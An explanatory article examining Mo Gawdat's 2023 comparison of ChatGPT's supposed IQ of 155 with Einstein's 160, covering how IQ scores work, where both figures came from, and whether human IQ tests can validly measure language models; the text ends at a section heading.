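# Mo Gawdat's comparisons of ChatGPT's IQ with human intelligence

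## What Mo Gawdat said, and what an IQ score is

Mo Gawdat is an Egyptian author and former Google executive who speaks and writes about artificial intelligence for a general audience. In a podcast interview on 1 June 2023, he said that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had an IQ of 155, and compared that with 160 for Albert Einstein. IQ, or intelligence quotient, is a score psychologists designed to show where one person's test result falls among other people's, and Gawdat applied it to a machine.

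According to the episode description for The Diary Of CEO's *EMERGENCY EPISODE* (2023), Gawdat worked at IBM, NCR and Microsoft before joining Google in 2007 to start its business in emerging markets. In 2013 he moved to Google X, the company's laboratory for experimental technology, where he became chief business officer before leaving in 2018. He dates his alarm about AI to a Google X experiment in which a large group of robotic arms repeatedly tried to pick toys out of a basket. One Friday a single arm lifted a yellow ball, and by Monday every arm could do it, although nobody had programmed the movement. In 2021 he published *Scary Smart*, a book about where AI is heading and how ordinary people might influence it.

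His audience is large. Steven Bartlett, who hosts The Diary of a CEO, told him in the 2023 interview that their previous conversation had been the most shared podcast episode on Apple in the United Kingdom in 2022. The press reports what he says on the show, as Fortune (2025) did when he dismissed the idea that AI will create new jobs for people. He has also continued to use IQ points when talking about AI. The Diary Of CEO's *Tech Whistleblower* (2026) advertised his advice on getting a "400-point IQ boost" from AI. *Mo Gawdat Calls for Rethinking Education in Age of AI* (Temerkhan, 2026) reports that, at a summit in Baku that ended on 1 December 2026, he proposed that teachers set a "105 IQ task" for students to do without AI and then a "250 IQ task" for which they may use anything.

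### The statement of June 2023

Gawdat's book describes three developments he calls "inevitables". The first is that nobody will stop AI, because no company or country trusts its rivals to stop. The second is that AI will become significantly smarter than people, and the third is that bad things will happen along the way. He used the IQ figures to give listeners a sense of the second. At its strongest, the book predicts that AI will be a billion times smarter than people by 2045.

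In The Singju Post's transcript, *Ex-Google Officer Finally Speaks Out On The Dangers Of AI!*, Gawdat says that ChatGPT has an IQ of 155, Einstein 160, and the smartest human on the planet 210, "or 208 or something like that". He adds that it doesn't matter which, since "we're matching Einstein with a machine". The transcript is garbled around the 155, but he seems to have called it a "simulated" IQ. He doesn't name a test or anyone who had given one.

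Taken literally, an IQ of 155 puts ChatGPT slightly below Einstein and far below the smartest human, so the figure cannot by itself show that machines will overtake people. Gawdat uses it as a starting point, arguing that a machine already near the top of the human range, and improving fast, will soon be far beyond it. His argument depends mostly on the speed of improvement, but a listener who doubts the starting point has no reason to accept the conclusion.

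It is also unclear which model Gawdat meant. In the spring of 2023, the free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, while paying subscribers had been able to use GPT-4, a newer and stronger model, since March. OpenAI reported in its launch announcement, *GPT-4*, that GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers, while GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10%. A score for "ChatGPT" therefore means little unless we know which model produced it. Gawdat knew the models differed, since he went on to call GPT-4 ten times smarter than GPT-3.5, but he did not say which one the 155 referred to.

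### How he qualified it

Later in the same conversation, Gawdat took back much of what the comparison suggests. He said GPT is "actually not a very intelligent machine", with about 2,000 lines of code, and that it simply predicts the next word. He compared it to an American child who can recite all the states and presidents. Visitors think the child is a prodigy, but the parents have made the child memorise a list. In his account, ChatGPT does the same with trillions of pages, and its real feat is that it can repeat the material in the style of Shakespeare or anyone else. He said it could not yet produce something new, as he had with the happiness equation in his first book, but would be able to very soon.

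He was right about next-word prediction. OpenAI trained the base version of GPT-4 to predict the next word in a document, then adjusted its behaviour using human feedback. But a system trained to predict the next word could score high or low on a test, so we can't infer its abilities from the training method alone.

Bartlett then objected to Gawdat's remark about novelty, saying that he had asked ChatGPT for a paradoxical truth that nobody had stated before and could not find its answers online. Gawdat agreed. He said that human ingenuity is itself an algorithm that lists the possible solutions to a problem, removes those that people have already tried, and keeps the rest. He added that ChatGPT could do the same with a prompt.

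Three weeks earlier, in *From the Moonshot Factory to Happiness*, a speech to an investment firm's conference in Edinburgh, Gawdat (2023) was more cautious about ChatGPT's intelligence. He said that he did not count it as smarter than people, whatever exams it had passed, because it lacked "full cognition". He likened it to a single neural network within a human brain, just as all the world's self-driving cars together amount to only the driving part of one. But he was much less cautious about IQ, repeating an assumption that GPT-4's was 1,600.

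These statements are hard to reconcile. If ChatGPT's answers are mostly recitation, as the comparison with the drilled child suggests, a high test score is poor evidence that it is intelligent. Gawdat never says whether he would give up the comparison or stop treating the score as evidence of intelligence. His definition of intelligence also covers much more than an IQ test does. It starts with awareness of one's surroundings through the senses and extends to analysis, a grasp of time, planning and solving problems. IQ tests sample the analysis and problem solving but have little to do with awareness of one's surroundings.

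### What the scale measures

The first IQ scores were quotients. A tester estimated a child's mental age, meaning the age at which a typical child performs equally well, divided it by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100. A six-year-old who performed like a typical nine-year-old scored 150. The method fails for adults, because a typical forty-year-old does not perform twice as well as a typical twenty-year-old. The American psychologist David Wechsler popularised a replacement method with his 1939 test, and the major tests have since adopted that method.

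The modern score is a deviation IQ. A test publisher first gives the test to a large sample of people, the norm group, and works out the average result for each age. That average becomes 100. The publisher then calculates the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the results spread around the average, and sets it equal to 15 points. Anyone who takes the test later gets a score by the formula

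IQ = 100 + 15z

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the person's result lies above the average for that age (below it, z is negative). Suppose that people of a certain age get 40 questions right on average, with a standard deviation of 6. Someone who gets 52 right is 12 questions above the average, or two standard deviations, and so has an IQ of 100 + 15 × 2 = 130.

Publishers fit the scores to the normal distribution, or bell curve, which makes it possible to calculate how rare any score is. For ChatGPT's supposed 155, z is 55 divided by 15, or about 3.67, and about 1 person in 8,000 scores at least that far above the average. For Einstein's 160, z is exactly 4, and the figure is about 1 in 32,000. In a city of eight million, roughly 1,000 people would score 155 or more and 250 would score 160 or more.

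| IQ | z | People at or above this score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1 in 2 |
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 |
| 155 | 3.67 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 210 | 7.33 | 1 in 9 trillion |

The figures near the bottom of the table are calculated from the curve, not from counts of people. A norm group usually has a few thousand members, too few to expect even one person with a score of 155. All IQ scores also contain measurement error, which is often larger for high scores than for low ones, as Haier (2014) points out in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*. The five-point gap between 155 and 160 is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, even between two people who took the same test on the same day. The rarity of a score also depends on the test. Some older editions of the Stanford–Binet, another well-known IQ test, used a standard deviation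 of 16, which gives a score of 160 a rarity of about 1 in 11,000.

The last row shows a problem with Gawdat's figure for the smartest human. With about eight billion people alive, the highest-ranked person would have a deviation IQ of roughly 195. A score of 210 would take a population more than a thousand times larger. Figures above 200 make more sense as mental-age quotients, which a precocious child can reach. For example, a five-year-old who performs like a typical eleven-year-old scores 220. If Gawdat's 208 or 210 is a mental-age quotient, it is on a different scale from a modern adult's 155, and he should not have put them in one list.

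### A rank, not an amount

An IQ score is like a runner's finishing place in a marathon. The place shows how many people the runner beat but not how fast anyone ran, and the same time could win one race and come fortieth in another. Haier, a psychologist who has spent much of his career on intelligence and the brain, contrasts IQ points with inches, litres and grams, which measure amounts of something. IQ scores have meaning only relative to other people, so a person who scores 130 is not 30% smarter than a person who scores 100.

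He adds that a rise from 100 to 103 is not the same as a rise from 133 to 136. On the bell curve, the first takes a person past about 80 of every 1,000 people and the second past about 6, because far fewer people score in that higher range. We can't tell from the scores whether the two rises are equal gains in ability.

IQ is still useful. Haier regards intelligence testing as one of psychology's great successes, since the scores predict a good deal about people's lives and people with high scores tend to do well on many other kinds of mental task. But that success depends on comparing people with other people. ChatGPT belongs to no human age group and was not part of any norm group. For ChatGPT, "an IQ of 155" can mean at most that it got as many questions right as a person whose score only about 1 adult in 8,000 can match.

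Bartlett came close to this reading when he suggested that such systems were already smarter than 99.99% of the population, which, after rounding, is the rank of someone with an IQ of 155. Gawdat agreed, "100%". But when Bartlett then said that GPT-4 knows more than any human on Earth, Gawdat answered that it knows a thousand times more. That answer is about an amount, which an IQ score cannot express.

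The value of the comparison with Einstein depends on three questions. The first is whether the numbers are sound, given that the 155 matches a verbal score for ChatGPT that the psychologist Eka Roivainen had published that March, and the 160 is for Einstein, who died in 1955. The second is whether a score measures the same thing in a machine as in a person. The third is whether IQ points can be multiplied, as Gawdat did in the same interview when he multiplied Einstein's score by ten to get 1,600.

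## Where the scores of 155 and 160 come from

Gawdat named no source for either number when he compared ChatGPT with Einstein. The 155 probably comes from Eka Roivainen, an assessment psychologist at Oulu University Hospital in Finland, who gave ChatGPT part of a standard IQ test. *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered* (Roivainen, 2023), published in Scientific American on 28 March, nine weeks before the podcast, reported a Verbal IQ of 155.

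This link is an inference from the matching number and the dates. Other people were also scoring chatbots at the time, and Thompson (2021) keeps a running list of the results in *AI + IQ testing (human vs AI)*. The list includes two scores from David Rozado, a professor who used a different verbal test and got 147 for ChatGPT in January 2023 and 152 for GPT-4 in March. Roivainen's is the only 155 on the list, but Gawdat could have got the number from a news report without seeing the article.

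According to the digital analyst Brian Solis in *AInsights*, Gawdat told the Nordic Business Forum in Helsinki in September 2023 that GPT-4 had an estimated IQ of about 155, and likened it to Elon Musk. Verdict, a business technology site, reported his prediction from the same talk that AI could reach an IQ of 1,500 within a decade. Neither account gives a source for the 155. Gawdat was by then applying that number to GPT-4, although he had repeated a figure of 1,600 for the same model in Edinburgh that May.

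### How Roivainen tested ChatGPT

Roivainen used the third edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS), which dates from 1997. Its Full Scale IQ combines six verbal subtests, which produce a Verbal IQ, and five nonverbal subtests, which produce a Performance IQ. He copied the questions from five of the verbal subtests and gave them to ChatGPT in writing. The questions below are his own examples of each type.

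| Subtest | Typical question | ChatGPT's result |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | What does "gadget" mean? | Full two-point answers |
| Similarities | How are Harry Potter and Bugs Bunny alike? | Maximum score |
| Information | What is the capital of Ukraine? | Maximum score |
| Comprehension | What should you do if your TV catches fire? | Correct answers |
| Arithmetic | What is the average of these three numbers? | Every problem solved |

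The examiner marks each answer against the test manual. Explaining a gadget as a thing like a phone gets one point, while a proper definition gets two. The examiner then converts the points on each subtest to a scaled score, with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, and uses the scaled scores to find the IQ. *Development of the WAIS‐III* (Silva, 2008) explains that when a subtest is missing, examiners can often prorate by scaling up the total from the subtests they did give. Roivainen does not show his calculation, but he calls the 155 an estimate based on five subtests.

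The missing verbal subtest was Digit Span, in which the examiner reads out strings of numbers and the person repeats them forwards or backwards. Roivainen left it out because he thought ChatGPT had no equivalent of human short-term memory. That is debatable, since a chatbot can refer back to earlier text in the conversation. But that ability would also have made the subtest pointless, because it would be like testing a person's memory with the numbers written in front of them.

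Roivainen could not give ChatGPT any of the nonverbal subtests because they require looking at pictures, copying symbols and arranging coloured blocks. He argued that this mattered less than it might seem, since people with a high Verbal IQ usually have a high Full Scale IQ too. But that correlation comes from a sample of people, and he had no evidence that it held for a chatbot.

Even so, the result is more credible than a score from an online quiz, because a clinician gave real test questions and marked the answers by published rules. Those rules leave fairly little to the examiner's judgment. Silva reports correlations between different scorers of 0.95 for Vocabulary, 0.93 for Similarities and 0.91 for Comprehension, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Another psychologist marking the same answers would probably have reached a similar score, but we can't check this because Roivainen published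 neither the answers nor the separate subtest scores.

The marking rewards detail, which helps a chatbot. When ChatGPT was asked about two fictional characters, it went on to compare their adventures, friends and enemies, and Roivainen began using the button that stops a response. He had once taken the test himself, with a fellow student as examiner, and scored lower than ChatGPT, which he blamed mainly on his very brief answers.

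### The riddle about Sebastian

Roivainen did not conclude that ChatGPT could reason like a very intelligent person. He asked it for the first name of the father of Sebastian's children. The answer is Sebastian, but on 21 March ChatGPT replied that it did not have enough context to know which Sebastian he meant. Roivainen thought it was searching its store of facts about people called Sebastian when it only needed to think about the question.

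A person with a Verbal IQ of 155 would be expected to solve the riddle easily. Still, a single riddle is weak evidence, and this one has no norm group to show how many people would also get it wrong. Roivainen concluded from the combination of a very high score and a failure like this that IQ tests alone miss some aspects of intelligence. Gawdat uses the score in his comparison without mentioning this reservation.

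### Which model took the test

Roivainen identifies the test taker only as "ChatGPT". OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks before his article appeared, so he could have used either GPT-4 or the older GPT-3.5. He gives a date for the riddle but not for the IQ test, and he might have used different models for the two.

Thompson lists the result under the heading "GPT-4 = IQ 155", then adds in brackets that he is "assuming GPT-4". Anyone who reads only the heading will take the assumption for a fact. Rozado's scores don't help much in deciding which model Roivainen tested. On Rozado's test, the newer model scored only five points higher than the older one, which scored 147, so either could have produced a very high verbal score. If Roivainen tested GPT-4, his 155 was not a score for the free version of ChatGPT that any of Gawdat's listeners could try.

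### How a Verbal IQ became an IQ

A day after the article appeared, the technology site BGR's *ChatGPT took an IQ test, and its score was sky-high* (2023) left out the word "verbal" in its subheading, which gave the score as 155 "on an IQ test". The text still called it a Verbal IQ and explained which subtests were missing. It also opened with the release of GPT-4, which would lead many readers to assume that GPT-4 had earned the score.

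Roivainen shares the blame with the press, because he wrote of ChatGPT's "high IQ" later in his article, after explaining that he had measured only the verbal part. By the time Gawdat spoke, the number had come to mean intelligence in general, although he called that intelligence simulated.

This matters because a person's IQ normally includes the tasks that person finds hard, while a language model should do best on the verbal subtests. Roivainen started with Vocabulary for that reason, expecting it to be easy for a system trained on vast amounts of online text.

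### The top of the scale

Every test has a maximum score, however able the test-taker, and ChatGPT seems to have scored at or very near it. Roivainen reports maximum scores on two subtests and mentions no wrong answers on the other three. If the chatbot got almost everything right, then 155 is the score for a nearly perfect performance on this test.

The next edition of the WAIS, published in 2008, supports this reading. Pearson's product page, *Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale*, advertises improved ceilings and a wider range of Full Scale IQs. *Matters of Consequence* (Taub and Benson, 2013), which compares the two editions for use in court cases, describes a range that extends to 160 in the newer edition. The third edition therefore probably stopped a little lower, and 155 is a likely limit. This evidence concerns Full Scale IQ, however, and the limit for Verbal IQ may have been slightly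 different.

If 155 was the highest possible score on the test ChatGPT took, Einstein could not have scored 160 on it, so we can't use Gawdat's five-point gap to compare the two. We also can't say how far above 155 either might have scored on a harder test.

The norm group was also too small to provide much evidence about scores this high. Among its 2,450 members, we would expect 0.3 people with an IQ of 155 or more. The comparison group for any one age is even smaller. Silva reports that the publisher divided the sample into 13 age groups, most with 200 members. We would need about 40 groups of that size to expect one person with an IQ of 155 or more.

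Publishers therefore have to extend the scale beyond the people they have tested. In a review of the fourth edition, Canivez (2010) notes that its developers smoothed the distributions of combined scores by eye to remove irregularities. This is reasonable for a test meant for ordinary clinical use, but it means that the exact values of the highest scores depend partly on the method. Roivainen also does not say which age group he used to score ChatGPT.

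The age of the norms probably raised the score as well. Average performance on IQ tests has risen over the generations (the Flynn effect), so comparison with an old norm group inflates a score. Taub and Benson put the difference at about three points per decade, or about eight points over the 26 years from 1997 to 2023. Subtracting these would lower 155 to 147, a score that about 1 person in 1,200 would reach or exceed. This correction is rough because the trend in average scores may not be the same near the test's ceiling.

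### Einstein's 160

ChatGPT took a test, but Einstein almost certainly never did. Warne (2025), in *The Search For Albert Einstein’s IQ*, points out that the first successful intelligence test appeared in 1905, when Einstein was already an adult, and that it was for children. The first successful test for adults, the US Army's Alpha test, followed in 1917. By then Einstein was in his late thirties and living in Europe, with nothing obvious to gain from taking it. Warne is a psychologist whose company sells an IQ test, so he has no evident reason to play down the value of IQ scores.

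Warne searched for the origin of the 160 figure but found only a long series of guesses, mostly by journalists. In 1945 LIFE magazine wrote that a young Yale graduate with an IQ of 182 was 23 points below Einstein, which would make Einstein's 205. Nine years later the magazine gave him 192. Popular Mechanics reported an estimate of 207 in 1962 but noted that Einstein had never taken an IQ test. Malcolm Gladwell's 2008 book *Outliers* gives 150, which Warne traces to the television quiz *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?* One psychologist stated in a 2018 book that Einstein's IQ was 160, but cited nothing in support.

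The figure of 160 may be popular because it is the highest possible score on the modern WAIS, and writers wanted to give Einstein the highest score available. This is speculation, and it can't be the full explanation, because Warne also found a magazine from Einstein's lifetime that guessed "a little higher" than 160, decades before the fourth edition existed. If it is right, though, Gawdat was comparing the highest possible score on one edition of the WAIS with the highest on the next.

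Einstein may well have done brilliantly on an IQ test. In *What was Albert Einstein's IQ?* (Dolan, 2026), the education researcher Jonathan Wai observes that people with doctorates in physics tend to have very high IQs, and that Einstein's thought experiments suggest an exceptional ability to visualise. Dean Keith Simonton, a psychologist who studies genius, is more doubtful. He warns that such estimates confuse general ability with achievement in one field. Neither argument can establish whether Einstein would have scored 140 or 160, and therefore whether his score would have been below or above ChatGPT's 155.

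In 1926, the psychologist Catharine Cox pioneered methods for estimating the IQ of people who never took a test, using biographical records of historical figures. Warne regards the approach as reputable but found that nobody had applied it to Einstein.

### The smartest human's 210

Gawdat's figure for the smartest human, "210" or perhaps "208", is too high to be a believable deviation IQ. About 117 billion people have ever lived, and the chance that even one of them would reach 210 is a little over 1 in 100. Even a score of 208 would occur in only about 1 person in 3 trillion. No test could establish such a score, because no norm group could be large enough.

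The older mental-age quotient produces such numbers more easily, especially for young children. A four-year-old who performs like a typical eight-year-old scores 200, but a twelve-year-old with the same four-year lead scores only 133.

Gawdat did not say whom he had in mind, so the origin of his number is uncertain. The same figure, 210, also appears in older estimates of the IQs of geniuses. According to Fake IQ, an unsigned website about famous people's supposed IQ scores, Cox put the German writer Johann Wolfgang von Goethe at the top of her list with 210. Goethe died in 1832, more than seventy years before the first successful intelligence test.

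## Whether a human IQ test can measure a language model

Even if ChatGPT had scored an undisputed 155 on a complete, up-to-date IQ test, we would still have to ask whether the score means the same thing for a language model as for a person. This is a question of validity, the degree to which a test measures what people take it to measure.

Researchers give three main answers. Some hold that a high score on a demanding human test is real evidence of ability, whatever kind of system earned it. Others hold that the score is valid only for the population psychologists used to develop the test. A third group uses human tests but reports a separate result for each ability. Gawdat's comparison with Einstein depends on the first answer and on treating a verbal score as a measure of overall intelligence.

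### The case for taking a high score seriously

The idea of giving IQ tests to machines is much older than ChatGPT. *AI Psychometrics* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Thomas Evans presented a program in 1964 that solved geometric analogies from intelligence tests, and that the AI pioneer Allen Newell proposed in 1973 that AI should take the WAIS or the Stanford–Binet. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) describes a harder challenge, which Douglas Detterman set after IBM's Watson computer beat two champions of the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011. Experts on human intelligence would write new IQ tests, and a machine would have to pass them without any preparation for those questions.

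The reasoning behind such proposals is that nobody can observe intelligence directly, in people or in machines, so we infer it from what they can do. If a machine solves difficult new problems of many kinds, it seems arbitrary to dismiss that evidence because the machine works differently from a brain.

This argument is most convincing when the questions are new and the tasks are varied. ChatGPT's score of 155 came from five verbal subtests of a test published in 1997, so it meets neither condition well.

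### Why a few subtests are enough for people

An IQ test samples only a small part of what a person can do. It works because people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others. Ilić and Gignac put the average correlation between a wide range of cognitive tests at 0.45 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. A single general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the differences between people's scores.

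A correlation lets us predict one score from another. If two tests have a correlation of r, the expected score on the second is

expected score = 100 + r × (first score − 100)

If two tests have a correlation of 0.5, a person who scores 155 on one should score about 128 on the other, which is still higher than about 97% of people. Roivainen relied on this pattern when he argued that the missing nonverbal subtests mattered little.

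However, psychologists found this correlation between abilities by testing people, and it may not hold for machines. An engineer can build a system that does one thing very well and nothing else. Evans's program could solve geometric analogies, but that was no reason to expect it could define a word. So we can't infer much about a model's general ability from a verbal score until someone shows that the same abilities are correlated in models.

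### Whether the pattern holds in models

Ilić and Gignac found that language models that do well on one language-based test tend to do well on others. They took the results of thousands of models from a public website and removed near-duplicates, which left 591 models with scores on 12 tests of reasoning, reading, mathematics and specialist knowledge. Every pair of tests was positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.73, well above the average in humans. A general factor accounted for 66% of the differences between models.

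This is the best statistical support for treating a model's ability as general. But none of the 12 tests covered visual tasks, memory span or speed, and similar tests naturally correlate more strongly. The two researchers also leave open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning skill a model acquired from its training material.

Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024), in *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, tried a wider range of tasks. They gave ten models subtests from the fourth edition of the WAIS, and clinical psychologists marked the answers against the norms for people aged 25 to 29. The six models that could process images also took the visual subtests. The table shows the scores of five models on the IQ scale.

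| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Visual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 143 | 139 | Not tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 150 | 50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |

With the formula above and r = 0.5, we would expect a person with GPT-4 Turbo's verbal score of 136 to score about 118 for visual reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo scored 50, which is 86 points below its verbal score. Only about 0.2% of the people in the norm group had a gap that large. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues could not calculate a full IQ for any of the models because they found no fair way to give the processing speed subtests.

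GPT-3.5 Turbo's verbal score was also seven points higher than GPT-4 Turbo's, although GPT-4 had done far better than GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's simulated bar exam. The verbal score is therefore a poor guide to which model is more capable, let alone to how either compares with Einstein.

The two studies can be reconciled, because a correlation across models shows that models which do better on one task tend to do better on another, not how any of them compare with people. Suppose three models score 130, 135 and 140 on verbal tasks and 50, 55 and 60 on visual ones. The correlation is perfect, but anyone who used a model's verbal score as an estimate of its visual score would be 80 points too high. To give a model an IQ on the human scale, we would need its abilities to be in the same proportions as a person's, and in 2024 they clearly were not.

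### Norms that come from people

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop new tests for it. They compare the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but nobody would conclude from a reading of zero that the robot is dead.

Their main technical point concerns measurement invariance, which means that a test works in the same way for different groups. In a simple version of the theory, a person's result on a question is

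X = α + λξ + ε

where ξ is the ability the test is meant to measure, α reflects how easy the question is, λ shows how strongly the result depends on the ability, and ε is random error. We can compare the scores of two groups only if α and λ are the same for both. Otherwise, equal scores may come from unequal abilities.

A correct answer to a vocabulary question can be weaker evidence of reasoning ability for a language model than for a person. A person usually learns a rare word by meeting it a few times and working out the meaning, so a large vocabulary is a sign of quick learning. A language model's training data may contain the word thousands of times, along with its dictionary definition, which would make the question easier for the model than for a person of the same reasoning ability.

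Direct tests of invariance have mostly concerned personality and attitudes, not IQ. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then had them do practical tasks such as writing reference letters for men and women. The scores did not match the models' behaviour, and for sexism and racism the correlation was sometimes negative. Li and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion after finding that four models' answers to a questionnaire about Amazon's product recommendations generally met the usual criteria of validity. But each model's earlier answers remained in its context, which may have made its answers more consistent.

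The test results still show what a model can do, such as solve every arithmetic problem on the WAIS. *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2023), a review of programs that solve visual puzzles, recommends saying at most that a system solves a test better than people do, without drawing conclusions about its intelligence. On that reading, Roivainen's result is still impressive, but it doesn't support a comparison with Einstein.

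### Stored text and leaked questions

Two of the subtests Roivainen used, Vocabulary and Information, mainly test knowledge found in dictionaries and encyclopedias. A model trained on such material has an advantage even if its training data didn't include the test. In the 2024 study, nine of the ten models got the maximum score on Information, including Gemini Nano, a small model that Google designed to run on devices. But Gemini Nano scored in the lowest 0.1% of people on Similarities, which tests the ability to explain how two things are alike, so its general knowledge was a very poor guide to that ability.

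A separate problem is contamination, which occurs when the training data contain the test questions or close copies of them. Psychologists know of a milder version in people. Fodor (2025) notes in *Line Goes Up?* that coaching for an IQ test raises a person's score but makes it a worse predictor of their performance on other tasks. He also cites a test on which GPT-4 correctly answered 65% of publicly available physics questions but only 26% of newly generated ones. Part of that drop may be because the new questions were harder.

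We don't know how much of the 1997 WAIS was in ChatGPT's training data. Later models' scores have risen, but *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) points out that training on more data may raise a model's IQ score without making it more intelligent.

### Public and unpublished questions in 2026

One way to reduce contamination is to use unpublished questions. The journalist Maxim Lott does this in one of the two IQ tests he gives models on his website, Tracking AI. That test consists of questions he keeps offline. The other is Mensa Norway's public test of 35 visual puzzles. Each puzzle is a pattern of shapes with a piece missing, so it requires no vocabulary or general knowledge.

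Models have improved greatly on the public test. According to NetEase's *门萨智商测试被AI考爆了！151满分登顶，99.97%人类被碾压* (2026), a Chinese news report, some models solved only six puzzles in early 2024, about as many as random guessing would get, and the best model scored just above the human average. By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and the version of GPT-6 Astra that works from images had solved all 35 puzzles seven times in a row. The visual weakness that Galatzer-Levy and colleagues found has therefore largely gone, at least for puzzles of this type.

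Tracking AI converts 35 correct answers to an IQ of 151, but Mensa Norway caps people's scores at 145. Tracking AI's scale is also very coarse at the top, where a single mistake lowers the score from 151 to 148.

Models score lower on the unpublished questions. In July, ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had scored 136, the first result above 130, ahead of Claude 5 Fable's 130. The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol, one version of that model, with OpenAI's o3. The o3 results come from CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*.

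| Model | Public test | Unpublished test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (2025) | 136 | 116 | 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | 145 | 136 | 9 |

Contamination of the public scores could explain the differences, although the unpublished questions may simply be harder. Leaked answers probably don't explain the 20-point rise on the unpublished test. That rise is good evidence that models have become better at finding patterns in unfamiliar puzzles, which supports the first position. Models may still have learned the usual types of rule from other puzzles, as people do when they practise.

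An AI's IQ score also means little without the name of the test. GPT-5.6's score of 136 is 19 points below the one Roivainen reported for ChatGPT in 2023, even though GPT-5.6 is far more capable. The two tests differ in content, norms and highest possible score, so comparing these scores doesn't measure progress.

### A profile instead of a single number

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) use tests of human ability but not a single IQ score. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure progress towards it, they score AI on ten of the broad abilities in Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points.

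The last column of the table is a rough judgment of how well the five subtests that Roivainen gave ChatGPT cover each ability.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Covered by the five verbal subtests |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Yes |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | Partly |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | Arithmetic only |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Slightly |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Slightly |
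| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | No |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | Partly |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | No |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | No |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | No |
| Total | 27 | 57 | |

GPT-4 may have been the model that scored 155. In this profile, it gets 8 out of 10 for general knowledge and 0 for reasoning about new problems, which would explain how a model could do so well on the WAIS and still fail the riddle about Sebastian. The profile also shows where GPT-5 improved, which an IQ score could hardly show because it was already at the top of the scale.

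A total score can still be misleading. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but cannot store new memories, so they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to weighting the ten scores equally because a high score for speed can make up for having no memory. The weights matter less when readers can see all ten scores.

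These percentages are not ranks among people, so we can't convert them to an IQ. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes a method that comes closer to producing such ranks. Researchers would test a system on ten mental faculties with unpublished tasks, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and report the percentage of those adults the system outperforms on each faculty. This would keep the useful part of an IQ score, the comparison with other people, without assuming that one faculty predicts the rest. The paper illustrates the method with hypothetical systems, so we can't yet use it to compare any real model with people.

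One difficulty is deciding whether to test a language model with or without its tools. Burnell and colleagues want to include the tools built into an AI system, but acknowledge that this is like saying a calculator makes a person more intelligent. ChatGPT took the WAIS without such tools, as people do, but many current systems can search the web or run programs.

### How uneven models still are

GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models would probably score higher on several of the ten abilities. But a model that gets a perfect score on hard puzzles may still sometimes get easy questions wrong.

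In November 2026, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a test that asks simple everyday questions repeatedly and with slight variations. According to Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026), the best models solved almost every type of task at least once, but none of the 18 answered every repetition and variation correctly. An IQ test normally asks each question once, so it can miss such unreliability.

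### Gawdat's own definition of intelligence

Gawdat uses "intelligence" to mean a cycle that runs from awareness of one's surroundings to a decision. The verbal subtests that ChatGPT took cover only the middle of this cycle. Similarities and Arithmetic require analysis and problem solving. Vocabulary and Information mostly require stored knowledge, which helps at every stage but isn't one of the stages.

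The subtests hardly measure noticing and deciding, the first and last parts of Gawdat's definition of intelligence. ChatGPT did not have to notice anything, because Roivainen typed in each question. The closest the test comes to a decision is a Comprehension question about what to do if a television catches fire, but the person taking the test does not have to see the smoke, choose under pressure or live with the result. The score of 155 therefore covers only part of intelligence as Gawdat defines it.

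Current models cover more of the cycle, since they can process images and carry out long software tasks that require planning. A verbal IQ score would not reflect this progress. In 2026, Gawdat came close to arguing for a profile of abilities when he remarked that the smartest person is not the smartest at everything. This is true of people even though their abilities tend to be correlated, and the results for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5 suggest it is even more true of language models.

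## Whether IQ can be multiplied, and what the figures do in his forecasts

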